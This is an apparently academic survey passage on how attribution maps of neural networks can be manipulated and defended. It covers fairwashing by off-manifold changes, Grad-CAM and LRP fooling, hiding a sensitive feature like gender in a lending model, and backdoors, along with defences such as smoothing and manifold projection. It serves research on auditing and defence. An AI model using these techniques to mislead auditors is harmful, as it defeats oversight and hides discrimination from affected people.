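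Sometimes the network itself is at fault. A lender's model that really did switch from income to neighbourhood at a difference of 0.01, and ignored the other rating however much it changed, would be making erratic decisions. An attribution that stayed the same across the switch would hide this from the auditor. An unstable map doesn't show whether the network is at fault. To find out, the auditor has to change the ratings by larger amounts and see how the decision responds.

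## Changing the model so that its attributions mislead

Without changing any input, an attacker who supplies the model can deliver a network that makes practically the same predictions as an unmanipulated one but produces different attributions for every input. This is possible because training and testing use only the network's outputs on realistic data, while its gradients also depend on its outputs at nearby points outside that data.

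Suppose the lender's two ratings always agree, so that x₁ = x₂ for every applicant. Compare a model that uses only income with a modified version, where c can be any number:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

f′(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂)

The added term is zero for every applicant, so no test on applicants can distinguish the two models. But the gradient of f is (1, 0), while that of f′ is (1 + c, −c). With c = −1, the gradient is (0, 1), which attributes every decision to the neighbourhood. With c = 10, it is (11, −10), which makes a good neighbourhood appear to count heavily against an applicant.

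Integrated gradients doesn't help here, because f′ has the same gradient everywhere. With the baseline (0, 0), the scores at (1, 1) are again (1 + c, −c), and they add up to 1 as completeness requires.

The attacker can't change the sum of the two derivatives, though. It is always 1, the rate at which the output rises when both ratings rise together, and the data determine that rate. The attacker can change the gradient only along the direction (1, −1), in which no two applicants differ. If the ratings typically differ by 0.01 instead of agreeing exactly, the outputs of the two models typically differ by 0.01 × |c|, which is hard to notice for c = −1 but not for c = 100.

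### Data that fill only a thin part of the input space

Realistic photographs make up a tiny part of all possible arrays of pixel values, and random changes to the pixels almost always lead out of it. Researchers call this thin part the data manifold. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, extended the argument above to curved manifolds and arbitrary target maps. They assume that the data lie exactly on a smooth, closed surface S with d dimensions, inside an input space with a much larger number of dimensions D. They also assume that the derivatives of the original classifier g are bounded. For any target map, there is then another classifier that equals g everywhere on S and whose gradient satisfies

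mean squared error (gradient, target) ≤ d/D at every point of S

once the derivatives and the target have been scaled so that none exceeds 0.5. Because the classifiers agree on S, they have the same training, validation and test error.

The proof uses coordinates in which d directions run along the surface and the other D − d lead away from it. For each direction that leads away, the proof adds a term equal to the distance from the surface times the desired score. These terms vanish on S, like c(x₁ − x₂), but their derivatives don't. Only the d directions along the surface keep their old derivatives, and each contributes at most 1/D to the error. Anders and colleagues prove the result for the plain gradient, gradient times input and the epsilon rule of LRP.

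If images with 3,072 features lay on a 30-dimensional manifold, the bound would be about 0.01. That bound is less impressive for sparse targets. When 1% of the target's scores are 0.5 and the rest are 0, even a blank map has an error of only 0.0025. The theorem also proves only that a suitable function exists, not that a network of a given size can represent it or that an attacker can find it.

Anders and colleagues illustrate the linear case with a loan classifier that gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. They add a third feature, taxes, which always equals 0.4 times income. Adding 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score changes no decisions, but it changes the gradient from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1,000), so income and taxes now appear to determine the decisions.

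Gender still has its old score of 0.9, however, and the other scores are just much larger in magnitude. For a man with an income of 1, gradient times input gives 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −400 for taxes. An auditor who knew that taxes are determined by income could add those two scores to get 0.1 and see that gender matters more. To lower gender's own score, the lender would need a feature that duplicates gender.

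Anders and colleagues trained copies of image classifiers for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 to reproduce the original networks' outputs while making their attribution maps show the number 42. On test images, the maps had a structural similarity (SSIM) of about 0.8 to the target, while accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single manipulated network produced misleading maps for the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

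### A function added to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, describe a manipulation that needs no assumption about the data. Adding the same function h(x) to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(h(x)), which cancels. The probabilities therefore stay the same for every input, but the gradient of each logit changes by ∂h/∂x.

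For example, a classifier with the logits S₁ = x₁ and S₂ = 0 uses only x₁. If we add x₂ − x₁ to both logits, they become x₂ and x₂ − x₁. The gradient of S₁ changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), but the probabilities still depend only on x₁. An auditor who sees only probabilities can't detect this even with artificial inputs, whereas a single input with x₁ ≠ x₂ would distinguish f from f′.

Ordinary training doesn't determine h either, because the usual loss depends only on the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers at all.

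The simplest remedy is to differentiate the log-probability instead:

log P_c(x) = S_c(x) − log Σ_k exp(S_k(x))

An added h(x) appears in both terms and cancels. In the example, the gradient is (1 − P₁) × (1, 0) before and after the manipulation. This settles the objection about the softmax, but the gradients are very small when the network is confident. At x₁ = 5, the gradient is (0.007, 0), and Srinivas and Fleuret note that small errors in the network can easily dominate values near zero.

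It doesn't protect against other manipulations, because an attacker can also change the probabilities very slightly while changing their gradients a lot. Srinivas and Fleuret add a term ε sin(mx) to the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct class. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its derivative can change by as much as 10.

### Manipulating Grad-CAM and LRP

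The same ideas work in a network's inner layers. Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, added a feature map to the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 and made the next layer subtract its effect. In simplified form, the new logit is S + w(a − a₀), where the added activation a always equals a₀. The logit doesn't change, but its derivative with respect to a is w, which the attacker can make arbitrarily large. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by the logit's derivative with respect to that map, so the added map outweighs the others.

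Viering and colleagues built one network whose Grad-CAM map was always flat, one whose map always showed a smiley face, and one whose map varied with the image but was unrelated to the prediction. In the third network, the added map affects the logits through a sawtooth function that is steep but small, much like the sine above, and never exceeds 0.01. Accuracy on the ImageNet validation set was 71.592% for the original network and between 71.592% and 71.594% for the manipulated networks. With maps scaled to a maximum of 1, the L1 distance from the intended map was between 0.005 and 0.059.

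Viering and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM lacks implementation invariance. It differentiates with respect to an inner layer, which the attacker can rearrange without changing the outputs. They concede that anyone who inspects the architecture may find the extra parts.

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 networks already trained on ImageNet, without changing their architecture. The fine-tuning minimised the ordinary classification loss plus a penalty on the attribution maps. One penalty moved the highlights to the edge of the image, another lowered the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest, and a third moved the map's centre of mass. A fourth swapped the "African elephant" and "fire truck" maps on collages that contained both.

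The table gives the percentage of maps that the manipulation changed by more than a threshold. For the centre of mass, the threshold was a tenth of the image's diagonal. Heo and colleagues used 10,000 validation images for the first three manipulations and 200 collages for the swap. They computed LRP down to a late inner layer instead of down to the pixels.

| Manipulation | Method attacked | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
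|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight the edge | LRP | 87.5 | 83.2 | 26.6 |
| Highlight the edge | Grad-CAM | 89.2 | 97.3 | 81.8 |
| Lower the top pixels | LRP | 96.3 | 61.5 | 53.8 |
| Lower the top pixels | Grad-CAM | 96.0 | 99.9 | 98.3 |
| Move the centre of mass | LRP | 99.9 | 63.3 | 51.9 |
| Move the centre of mass | Grad-CAM | 81.0 | 67.3 | 72.7 |
| Swap classes (elephant maps) | LRP | 94.5 | 34.0 | 0.0 |
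| Swap classes (elephant maps) | Grad-CAM | 1.0 | 76.0 | 4.0 |

So spoiling a map was much easier than replacing it with a specific false one. The swap's success also varied between classes within the same network. On VGG19, Grad-CAM's maps changed as intended for 1% of the collages when it explained "elephant" but for 70% with "fire truck".

Changing a model to fool one attribution method sometimes fooled others. When Heo and colleagues moved ResNet50's LRP highlights to the edge of the image, 42% of its Grad-CAM maps and 81% of its gradient maps also passed the threshold. Attacking Grad-CAM in the same way fooled LRP on less than 1% of the images and the gradient on none.

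Heo and colleagues report that accuracy falls by about 2 percentage points. Their figures range from 0.2 to 3.1 points, so a customer who knows the original model's accuracy could notice the larger drops.

Heo and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning had changed what the network relies on, which would make the new maps correct. They used the DenseNet121 network whose top Grad-CAM pixels they had suppressed, disturbed pixels in order of importance, and measured how far the score fell. The scores of the original and manipulated networks fell almost identically when the order came from the original map. When it came from the manipulated map, the scores fell less than when pixels were disturbed at random. This is good evidence that the network still used the same pixels and that the new map was wrong, though it covers only one network and one manipulation.

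SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate. Changing VGG19 enough to make its SmoothGrad maps convincingly wrong reduced top-5 accuracy by about 10%, a large enough drop for a customer to notice.

### Hiding a sensitive feature

A supplier of a lending model may have a more specific aim, such as making gender look unimportant. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, retrained networks with an extra penalty on the derivative of the loss L with respect to the sensitive feature j:

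L′ = L + (α/n) Σ_i |∂L/∂x_ij|

The sum runs over the n people in the training data, and α was 3. The experiments covered four datasets, on income, credit, bank marketing and reoffending, and six explanation methods, including the plain gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP.

On the income data, gender's average rank (0 is the most important feature and 13 the least) went from 3.9 to 11.4 under integrated gradients, from 4.4 to 10.6 under LIME, and from 4.5 to 12.0 under SHAP. Across the datasets, retraining lowered average test accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points and changed the predictions for 7% to 19% of the people in the test sets. An auditor with the original model would almost certainly notice that many changed predictions, but an auditor who tested only accuracy might well pass the retrained model.

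A small function shows how a model can use a feature that has no gradient. Let x be 0 for one gender and 1 for the other, and let

f(x) = 3x² − 2x³

The output is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, yet the derivative, 6x − 6x², is zero for both. All the change happens between 0 and 1, where there are no people. But integrated gradients with the baseline 0 still gives x = 1 a score of 1, because it integrates the derivative across that gap. LIME and SHAP also compare outputs after larger changes. Flat slopes at the data points therefore can't explain why gender's rank fell under these three methods too. Part of the fall may have happened because the retrained networks depend less on gender than before.

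Dimanov and colleagues argue that the networks still used gender. The retrained networks were more accurate than networks trained with the sensitive feature held constant, so the feature must still have had some influence, though not necessarily as much as before. Six measures of fairness gave inconsistent results, with some models becoming fairer and others less fair.

Even an accurate attribution score of zero for a sensitive feature doesn't prove that a model is fair. Dimanov and colleagues give an example of a model that ignores age, but whose only mistake is to reject the one young person who deserves a good outcome.

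An attack by Slack and colleagues, which Dimanov and colleagues cite, fools LIME and SHAP with a model that can detect the altered inputs these methods rely on. The model gives fair outputs for those inputs while discriminating against real people. This requires changing the model's outputs at some distance from the data, whereas an attack on the plain gradient only has to change the slopes.

### Backdoors and poisoned training data

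The manipulations above affect the attribution maps of ordinary inputs, so someone who inspects enough maps may become suspicious. A backdoored model is harder to detect because its predictions and maps look normal until an input contains the attacker's secret pattern, called the trigger.

Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, reproduced such attacks on CIFAR-10. In one attack on Grad-CAM, the mean squared error between the manipulated network's maps and the original's was 0.01 for clean images and 0.33 for images with the trigger. Checking the maps for a sample of clean images would therefore reveal almost nothing about the attack.

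An attacker who can't access the finished weights could poison the training data instead. In the composite attack that Noppel describes, however, the attacker uses poisoned data to forge only the prediction, and still has to change each input to forge its attribution map. A supplier with access to the weights can build both effects into the model.

### Projecting the gradient onto the data manifold

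If the manipulation takes place in directions that lead away from the data, one can discard those directions. Anders and colleagues project the gradient onto the tangent space, which contains the directions that run along the data manifold at the given input. In the example with x₁ = x₂, the only such direction is (1, 1), and the projection replaces both entries of a vector by their average:

(1, 0) → (0.5, 0.5)

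(1 + c, −c) → (0.5, 0.5)

The manipulated model now gets the same attribution as the original, whatever c is. The projection also undoes the manipulation in the loan example with taxes. It turns both gradients into (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), so gender is again clearly the most important feature.

However, the projection gives (0.5, 0.5) both to a model that uses only income and to one that uses only the neighbourhood, so the auditor can no longer tell which rating the model uses. This is defensible for existing applicants, because the two models make the same decision on each of them, and those decisions contain no information about which rating matters. But the models differ on a new applicant with an income rating of 1 and a neighbourhood rating of 0.2. With an approval threshold of 0.5, the income model approves the loan and the neighbourhood model refuses it. The projection therefore removes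 information that an auditor needs to establish whether a lender uses a forbidden feature.

In practice, one also has to estimate the manifold. For MNIST and Fashion MNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbours in the training data. CIFAR-10 images are too far apart for this, so they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a few numbers and reconstructs them. They then used the directions in which its reconstructions vary. This took about 48 hours on four graphics cards. They describe the estimation as computationally demanding and difficult for larger images such as those in ImageNet.

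They also tested an attacker who knows about the projection and trains the model to falsify the projected maps directly. On Fashion MNIST, the projected maps were much harder to falsify than ordinary ones. The mathematical guarantee is weaker than that result may suggest, because it requires the two models to agree exactly on the manifold. Adding a small, steep ripple along the manifold changes the outputs very little, but the projection doesn't remove its effect on the gradient. The projection also doesn't remove the effect of adding the same function to every logit, unless one projects the gradient of a log-probability.

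### Checking and repairing a supplied model

A customer who receives a finished network can validate it before use, but accuracy, the easiest thing to check, is the least informative about this kind of manipulation. Inspecting the architecture would reveal Viering's extra branches but not Heo's fine-tuning. Adding random noise to the weights doesn't help much either. When Heo and colleagues did this to a manipulated ResNet50, its accuracy declined much like the unmanipulated network's, and the false maps largely remained.

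Passing an established sanity check does not protect an attribution method from being fooled. Adebayo and colleagues proposed randomising a network's weights to see whether its attribution maps change, as they should. Grad-CAM passes this test, but Viering and Heo each fooled it.

Disturbing the highlighted pixels is more promising, because it doesn't require the original model. In Heo's experiment, this test showed that the false map was worse than a random one. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring changes in probability or accuracy instead of logits. But the test can't expose f′ = x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂), because its gradient correctly describes f′. The customer needs the original model, or independent knowledge of how it should behave, to find out that someone has replaced f.

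Kadir and colleagues tried to repair backdoored models without retraining them. Their method replaces batch normalisation, which rescales each signal z in a layer:

output = γ × (z − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

In batch normalisation, μ and σ² are ordinarily averages stored during training, γ and β are learned, and ε is a small constant. Kadir and colleagues compared 36 attacked networks with the originals and found that part of the attack was stored in the learned values. They therefore drop γ and β and calculate μ and σ² from the current batch of images instead.

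The table shows results for a dual attack on CIFAR-10, in which the trigger changed both the prediction and the map. Relevance-CAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights feature maps by LRP relevance. The map error is the mean squared difference from the original network's maps.

| Method | Map error before and after repair | Attack success before and after | Accuracy on triggered images before and after |
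|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.21, 0.03 | 100%, 4% | 10%, 75% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.35, 0.04 | 100%, 1% | 10%, 84% |
| Relevance-CAM | 0.30, 0.02 | 100%, 1% | 10%, 85% |

The repair was less reliable for the plain gradient on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs. An explanation-preserving attack still succeeded on 57% of the triggered images, and the model's accuracy on the triggered images was only 25%. Kadir and colleagues blame the instability of the gradient itself, but that can't explain why the predictions also remained wrong.

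They tested the repair only on these two datasets of small images. It works best with more than five images in a batch, so the map for one image depends on which others the customer processes with it. Attackers can also avoid batch normalisation altogether. Kadir and colleagues found that the attacks that target the prediction succeeded every time on networks without it, and they leave a defence for such networks to future work. Vision transformers normally use another kind of normalisation, so the repair doesn't apply to them as it stands.

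## Smoothing and averaging the attributions of a trained model

The defences in this group can make a trained network's attributions more stable without changing its weights or predictions. They replace the plain gradient with the gradient of a smoothed copy of the network, or with an average over many attribution maps. They are meant to counter attackers who change the input. They do not help against the retuned lender's model f′ = x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂), because its gradient is (1 + c, −c) everywhere and averaging leaves it unchanged.

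An attack on an attribution optimises the input against one particular map. If the model's owner switches to a different map, old attacks may fail only because they weren't designed to target it. In a fair test, therefore, the attacker knows the defence and optimises against the new map directly.

### Softplus in place of ReLU

Dombrowski and colleagues replace every ReLU in a copy of the network with softplus_β(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)), the smooth curve they also used in their attack, and compute the attribution on that copy. The first derivative of softplus is s = 1/(1 + e^(−βz)), which rises gradually from 0 to 1, and its second derivative is βs(1 − s). Since s(1 − s) has a maximum of 1/4, at s = 1/2, the second derivative never exceeds β/4, so a smaller β makes the curve bend more gently.

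In the lender's network with β = 10, the gradient is (0.525, 0.475) at (1.00, 0.99) and (0.475, 0.525) at (0.99, 1.00). It changes by 0.071 instead of 1.41, and 0.071 matches the curvature bound of β/2 times the distance moved.

An attacker who wants a map as lopsided as (0.1, 0.9) now has to move each rating by about 0.115, compared with 0.005 to flip the plain gradient. But the small change still switches the highest-scored feature from income to the neighbourhood, so the smoothing doesn't help a lender that tells applicants only the main reason for a decision.

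In a deep network, the curvature also depends on the weights of all layers, so no single β suits every model. For VGG-16, Dombrowski and colleagues found that a β of around 1 worked well. When they lowered β on manipulated images, the original maps reappeared for all six attribution methods they had attacked.

### SmoothGrad as a defence

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, has a very similar effect. If the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 0.1, income stays the larger rating in 53% of the copies of (1.00, 0.99), so the average gradient is about (0.53, 0.47).

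The similarity isn't a coincidence, because softplus is exactly what one gets by averaging ReLU over a certain kind of noise:

softplus_β(z) = E[ReLU(z − ν)], where ν has the density β / (e^(βν/2) + e^(−βν/2))²

This is the logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the Gaussian and a standard deviation of about 1.81/β. We can prove the equation by differentiating both sides with respect to z. The derivative of ReLU(z − ν) is 1 if ν is below z and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability that ν is below z. For logistic noise, that probability is 1/(1 + e^(−βz)), which is the derivative of softplus. Both sides also approach 0 as z goes to −∞, so they are equal everywhere.

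Dombrowski and colleagues show that, for a single unit ReLU(w·x), SmoothGrad with logistic noise gives the gradient of a softplus unit. Their proof treats the noise along w as logistic, but if each feature gets independent logistic noise, this is only approximately true. The equality also doesn't extend to deeper networks, because noise in the input shifts all the units together, while softplus smooths each unit separately. In practice, the two methods still produced visually similar maps.

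The table compares them on the lender's example. UniGrad, described below, uses uniform noise, here with the same standard deviation of 0.1.

| Attribution | Before the attack | After the attack | L2 change | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 | 1 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | (0.525, 0.475) | (0.475, 0.525) | 0.07 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) | 0.08 | Typically 10 to 50 |
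| UniGrad | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) | 0.08 | 50 in the published tests |

Softplus takes the least computation and has no randomness. The SmoothGrad scores in the table are exact averages, which a real computation can only estimate. With 50 noisy copies, the estimated score for income is typically off from the exact 0.53 by 0.07, more than the 0.06 change caused by the attack. Two runs on the same untouched application can therefore differ more than the maps before and after an attack. The lender could reuse the same random numbers every time, but an attacker who learned them would know which 50 points to target.

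Wang and colleagues, in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, generalise the argument to networks of any depth. They show that SmoothGrad is the plain gradient of a different function, the network's output blurred with Gaussian noise. If the output never exceeds F in absolute value, the SmoothGrad map satisfies a Lipschitz bound with

K ≤ 2F/σ²

Doubling the noise therefore cuts the bound to a quarter. The bound holds for every input, but it can be very loose. For F = 1 and σ = 0.1 it gives K = 200, which allows a move of 0.0141 to change the map by 2.8, twice as much as the plain gradient changes in the example. The map actually changes by 0.08, which corresponds to a K of only 5.6.

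### Uniform noise and noise on the weights

Wang and colleagues also propose UniGrad, which averages the gradient over points drawn uniformly from a neighbourhood of fixed radius. They borrowed the idea from computer graphics, where surfaces are often smoothed by replacing each point with an average of its neighbours. Uniform averaging is also suited to proofs, and *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) uses it to certify attributions.

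*NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2021) adds noise to the network instead of the input. It multiplies each weight by a separate random number with a mean of 1, computes the map, repeats with fresh random numbers, and averages the maps. In the lender's network, this moves the model's boundary between the two ratings but leaves the applicant's input unchanged.

They choose the amount of noise by raising it until accuracy loses about 5% of its margin over chance. For a ten-class network with 90% accuracy, where chance is 10%, that means a drop to 86%. Their second method, FusionGrad, adds noise to both the weights and the input, each at half strength. They found that ten samples of each are enough, which requires 100 gradient computations if each noisy network is run on each noisy input.

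One experiment compared the methods on handwritten digits pasted onto random photographs, using maximum sensitivity, where lower is better. The plain gradient scored 0.076, SmoothGrad 0.059, NoiseGrad 0.022 and FusionGrad 0.015. The perturbations were random, so the results are good evidence that adding noise to the weights stabilises attribution maps against random disturbances, but the experiment didn't test NoiseGrad as a defence against an attack.

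### Attacks aimed at the smoothed maps

Dombrowski and colleagues let the attacker target the smoothed maps. They ran 100 attacks on each version, trying to make one image's map look like another's, and used 10 noisy copies per image for SmoothGrad. For both the gradient and LRP, the forged maps resembled their targets clearly less than without smoothing. Softplus and SmoothGrad offered about the same protection, and the perturbations were as visible as without smoothing or slightly more so.

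Wang and colleagues attacked each method separately on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 and 500 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-20. The table gives results for Dombrowski and colleagues' attack, averaged over perturbations of 2 to 16 per pixel on a 0-to-255 scale. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine similarity, so lower values mean a more stable map.

| Method | Cosine distance, ImageNet | Rank correlation, ImageNet | Cosine distance, CIFAR-10 | Rank correlation, CIFAR-10 |
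|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| UniGrad | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.63 |

On ImageNet, smoothing roughly halved the cosine distance. On CIFAR-10, the benefit was small, and SmoothGrad's rank correlation was lower than the plain gradient's. The noise level may explain part of the difference, since Wang and colleagues set SmoothGrad's noise to 20% of the pixel range on ImageNet and 10% on CIFAR-10.

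These figures may also overstate how well the defences work. The attacker took only 50 steps, while Ghorbani and colleagues had used 300 and Dombrowski and colleagues up to 4,000. The small number is understandable, because each step of an attack on an average of 50 noisy gradients takes about 50 times as much computation, but a patient attacker would take more steps.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could avoid this computation by attacking the plain gradient and hoping that the other maps change too. On 200 ImageNet photographs, these perturbations changed integrated gradients considerably more than they changed SmoothGrad or UniGrad. Switching from the plain gradient to integrated gradients therefore provides little defence, even against an attacker who doesn't know about the switch.

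### Averaging several attribution methods

*A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (Rieger and Hansen, 2020) scales the maps from the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and LRP so that each map's scores add up to 1, then averages them. This needs only three maps per input, and an attacker who forges just one of them changes the average by only a third as much as that map.

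Their theoretical argument assumes that a true map exists. For any set of maps,

average squared error of the maps = squared error of their mean + average squared distance of the maps from their mean

so the mean is at least as accurate as the typical method. It may still be worse than the best one, and the advantage disappears if all the methods make the same mistake. That happens in the lender's example. The plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros all switch from income to the neighbourhood together, and so does their average.

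In their first experiment, Rieger and Hansen assumed that the attacker doesn't know which method the owner will use. They attacked guided backpropagation on 100 images with VGG-16 and then computed LRP for the altered images. For most images, the LRP map moved much less towards the target. Transfer probably depends on how closely the methods are related, which would explain why Wang and colleagues observed successful transfer. Integrated gradients is an average of ordinary gradients, whereas guided backpropagation and LRP follow different rules in the backward pass.

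Baniecki and Biecek say the averaged map succeeded because the attacker targeted only one method. But Rieger and Hansen also tested an attacker who knows all three methods and their weights in the mixture, and attacks the average. The first two columns of results show how much closer the attack brought the map to the target, so 0 would be perfect protection. The last column comes from a separate attack that tried to remove all relevance from a square in the middle of the image.

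| Map under attack | Rise in correlation with the target | Rise in overlap of the top 10% of pixels | Mean squared change to the image | Relevance left in the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.0027 | 6% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.0110 | 2% |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.0047 | 1% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.0102 | 4% |
| Average of the first three | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.0013 | 14% |

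The average was harder to manipulate than any single method, but the attack still changed it substantially. The correlation rose by 0.54, and a map that has lost 86% of the relevance at its centre would mislead most readers. The comparison is also uneven, because the attack altered the images least when it targeted the average. Rieger and Hansen take the small perturbation as a further sign of robustness, but it could equally mean that the attacker could have altered the images more and didn't.

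### Discarding extreme scores

A few noisy copies with huge gradients can dominate an ordinary average. Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, therefore estimate the median of each feature's score over the noisy copies. Their method, MeTFA (median test for feature attribution), works with any attribution method and by default uses N = 10 copies and a significance level of 5%.

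Whatever the distribution of a feature's scores, each sampled score has an even chance of lying above the median, like a coin landing heads. If 9 or 10 of the 10 scores exceed a threshold h, the median is probably above h too, because a fair coin gives at least 9 heads in 10 tosses only 1.1% of the time. MeTFA then marks the feature as significantly important. Eight scores aren't enough, because a fair coin gives at least 8 heads 5.5% of the time. In the lender's example, each rating has the larger gradient in roughly half the copies, so the test would usually leave both undecided, which is sensible because the ratings are nearly equal.

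The 5% level applies to each feature separately. In a 224 by 224 image, about 540 pixels would pass as important by chance if every median lay exactly at the threshold. Gan and colleagues chose not to correct for this because doing so would require many more samples.

For a complete map, MeTFA sorts each feature's scores and averages only those inside a confidence interval for the median. With the default settings, the published formula averages the second to eighth smallest of ten scores. This drops one low score and two high ones, so the result is slightly too low.

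On a ResNet-50 with random noise in the input, the MeTFA maps varied 5% to 11% less than SmoothGrad maps made from the same number of copies. But the median isn't always more stable than the mean. At (1.00, 0.99), income's gradient is 1 in 53% of the copies and 0 in the rest, so the median is 1. At (0.99, 1.00), the median is 0. With thousands of copies, MeTFA would approach these medians and flip as completely as the plain gradient, while SmoothGrad would stay near (0.5, 0.5).

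Gan and colleagues tested MeTFA against attacks on 100 ImageNet images. The attacks on CAM, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, and on MASK, an optimisation-based method, changed the prediction and were meant to keep the original map. The attack on LRP kept the prediction and was meant to produce a chosen map. The defender always wants the final map to be far from the attacker's target. The table gives the mean absolute difference per pixel.

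| Method | No defence | MeTFA, attacker unaware | MeTFA, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.093 | 0.279 | 0.171 |
| LRP | 0.034 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| MASK | 0.145 | 0.167 | 0.165 |

For CAM, knowing about the defence restored more than half of the attack's lost effectiveness. It hardly helped for LRP and MASK, but MeTFA had protected MASK only slightly to begin with. The informed attacker used the same settings as the defender, which Gan and colleagues describe as the strongest case. However, the attacker's loss function also included a term for making the undefended map match the target. A real attacker could drop this term, since nobody will see that map, and the task would then be easier.

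A large distance from the target map also means something different for the two kinds of attack. If the attacker changed the prediction and wanted to keep the old map, any visible difference may reveal the attack. In the attack on LRP, a map far from the target could still be far from the original, but Gan and colleagues didn't report its distance from the original.

### Whether the map still describes the deployed model

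Rieger and Hansen object that the softplus defence classifies with one network and explains with another, which in their view defeats the purpose of an explanation. In the lender's model, an applicant with ratings of (0.45, 0.45) gets an output of 0.45 and is refused, because the threshold is 0.5. The softplus copy with β = 10 outputs 0.52 for the same applicant, so the lender would be explaining a refusal with a network that approves the loan.

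Too much smoothing can also attribute influence to a feature that has none. At (1.0, 0.2), the deployed model outputs 1 for any neighbourhood rating between 0 and 1. With β = 10, the neighbourhood gets a score of 0.0003, close to the correct value of 0, but with β = 1 it gets 0.31. Similarly, in a real network, DenseNet-121, softplus maps with β below 30 no longer resembled the ReLU maps, so Dombrowski and colleagues had to start their attacks at β = 30, although a β of around 1 had worked well as a defence on VGG-16.

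SmoothGrad is open to the same objection, since its map is the gradient of a blurred network. Bykov and colleagues found that the usual noise level of 10% to 20% is enough to push images across the decision boundary and considerably reduce accuracy. Part of the map therefore reflects how the network treats inputs it assigns to other classes. Bykov and colleagues suspect this is one reason SmoothGrad works, because gradients near the boundary contain useful information about the decision. Even if they are right, a reader who wants to know why the network classified this particular image also needs to know how wide a neighbourhood the map covers.

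Dombrowski and colleagues point out that their defence leaves the model unchanged, so its accuracy can't suffer. This is true of all the methods here, but the objection concerns the explanation. It has less force against SmoothGrad, because every gradient in SmoothGrad's average comes from the deployed network. The average therefore correctly describes that network over a neighbourhood instead of at one point. For the auditor who wants to know what the approval at (1.00, 0.99) was based on, (0.53, 0.47) is a better answer than (1, 0), and it is close to the Shapley values of 0.505 and 0.495. The same argument applies to softplus only where softplus matches an average over noise, which Dombrowski and colleagues proved for a single layer.

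The owner could remove the mismatch by using the softplus network for predictions as well. But Mehrpanah and colleagues warn that changing the activations of a trained network can degrade its performance. They also consider the benefit unclear for vision transformers, which normally already use a smooth activation, GELU.

An owner who keeps two networks can take the simple precaution of checking that both predict the same class for the input. This check would flag the refused applicant at (0.45, 0.45) but not the misleading score of 0.31 at (1.0, 0.2), because both networks approve that loan.

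## Training models to have stable attributions

Training for stable attributions changes the deployed network itself so that its ordinary attributions are harder to manipulate. The same network then makes the decisions and produces the explanations, whereas smoothing uses a separate network for each. This training can make the network less accurate and usually takes longer. Again, it protects only against attackers who change the input, since a dishonest supplier can skip the extra training.

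Most of these methods add a penalty to the training loss. Depending on the method, the penalty measures how much the attribution changes under a perturbation, how sharply the output curves, or how much the gradient changes direction.

### Penalising changes in the attribution

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, built their penalty on integrated gradients, but used the method in an unusual way. The baseline is the training example x, the input is a perturbed copy x′, and the output to explain is the loss L:

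IG_i(x, x′) = (x′_i − x_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂L(x + α(x′ − x))/∂x_i dα

The score IG_i is the part of the change in the loss that comes from feature i. Training then minimises

L(x) + λ × max over x′ of Σ_i |IG_i(x, x′)|

where x′ ranges over the permitted perturbations and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose we drop the absolute values and set λ = 1. By completeness, the scores add up to L(x′) − L(x), and the objective becomes

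L(x) + max over x′ of {L(x′) − L(x)} = max over x′ of L(x′)

This is the adversarial training objective, so ordinary adversarial training already penalises the attributed change in the loss. However, it lets positive and negative scores cancel, which the absolute values prevent.

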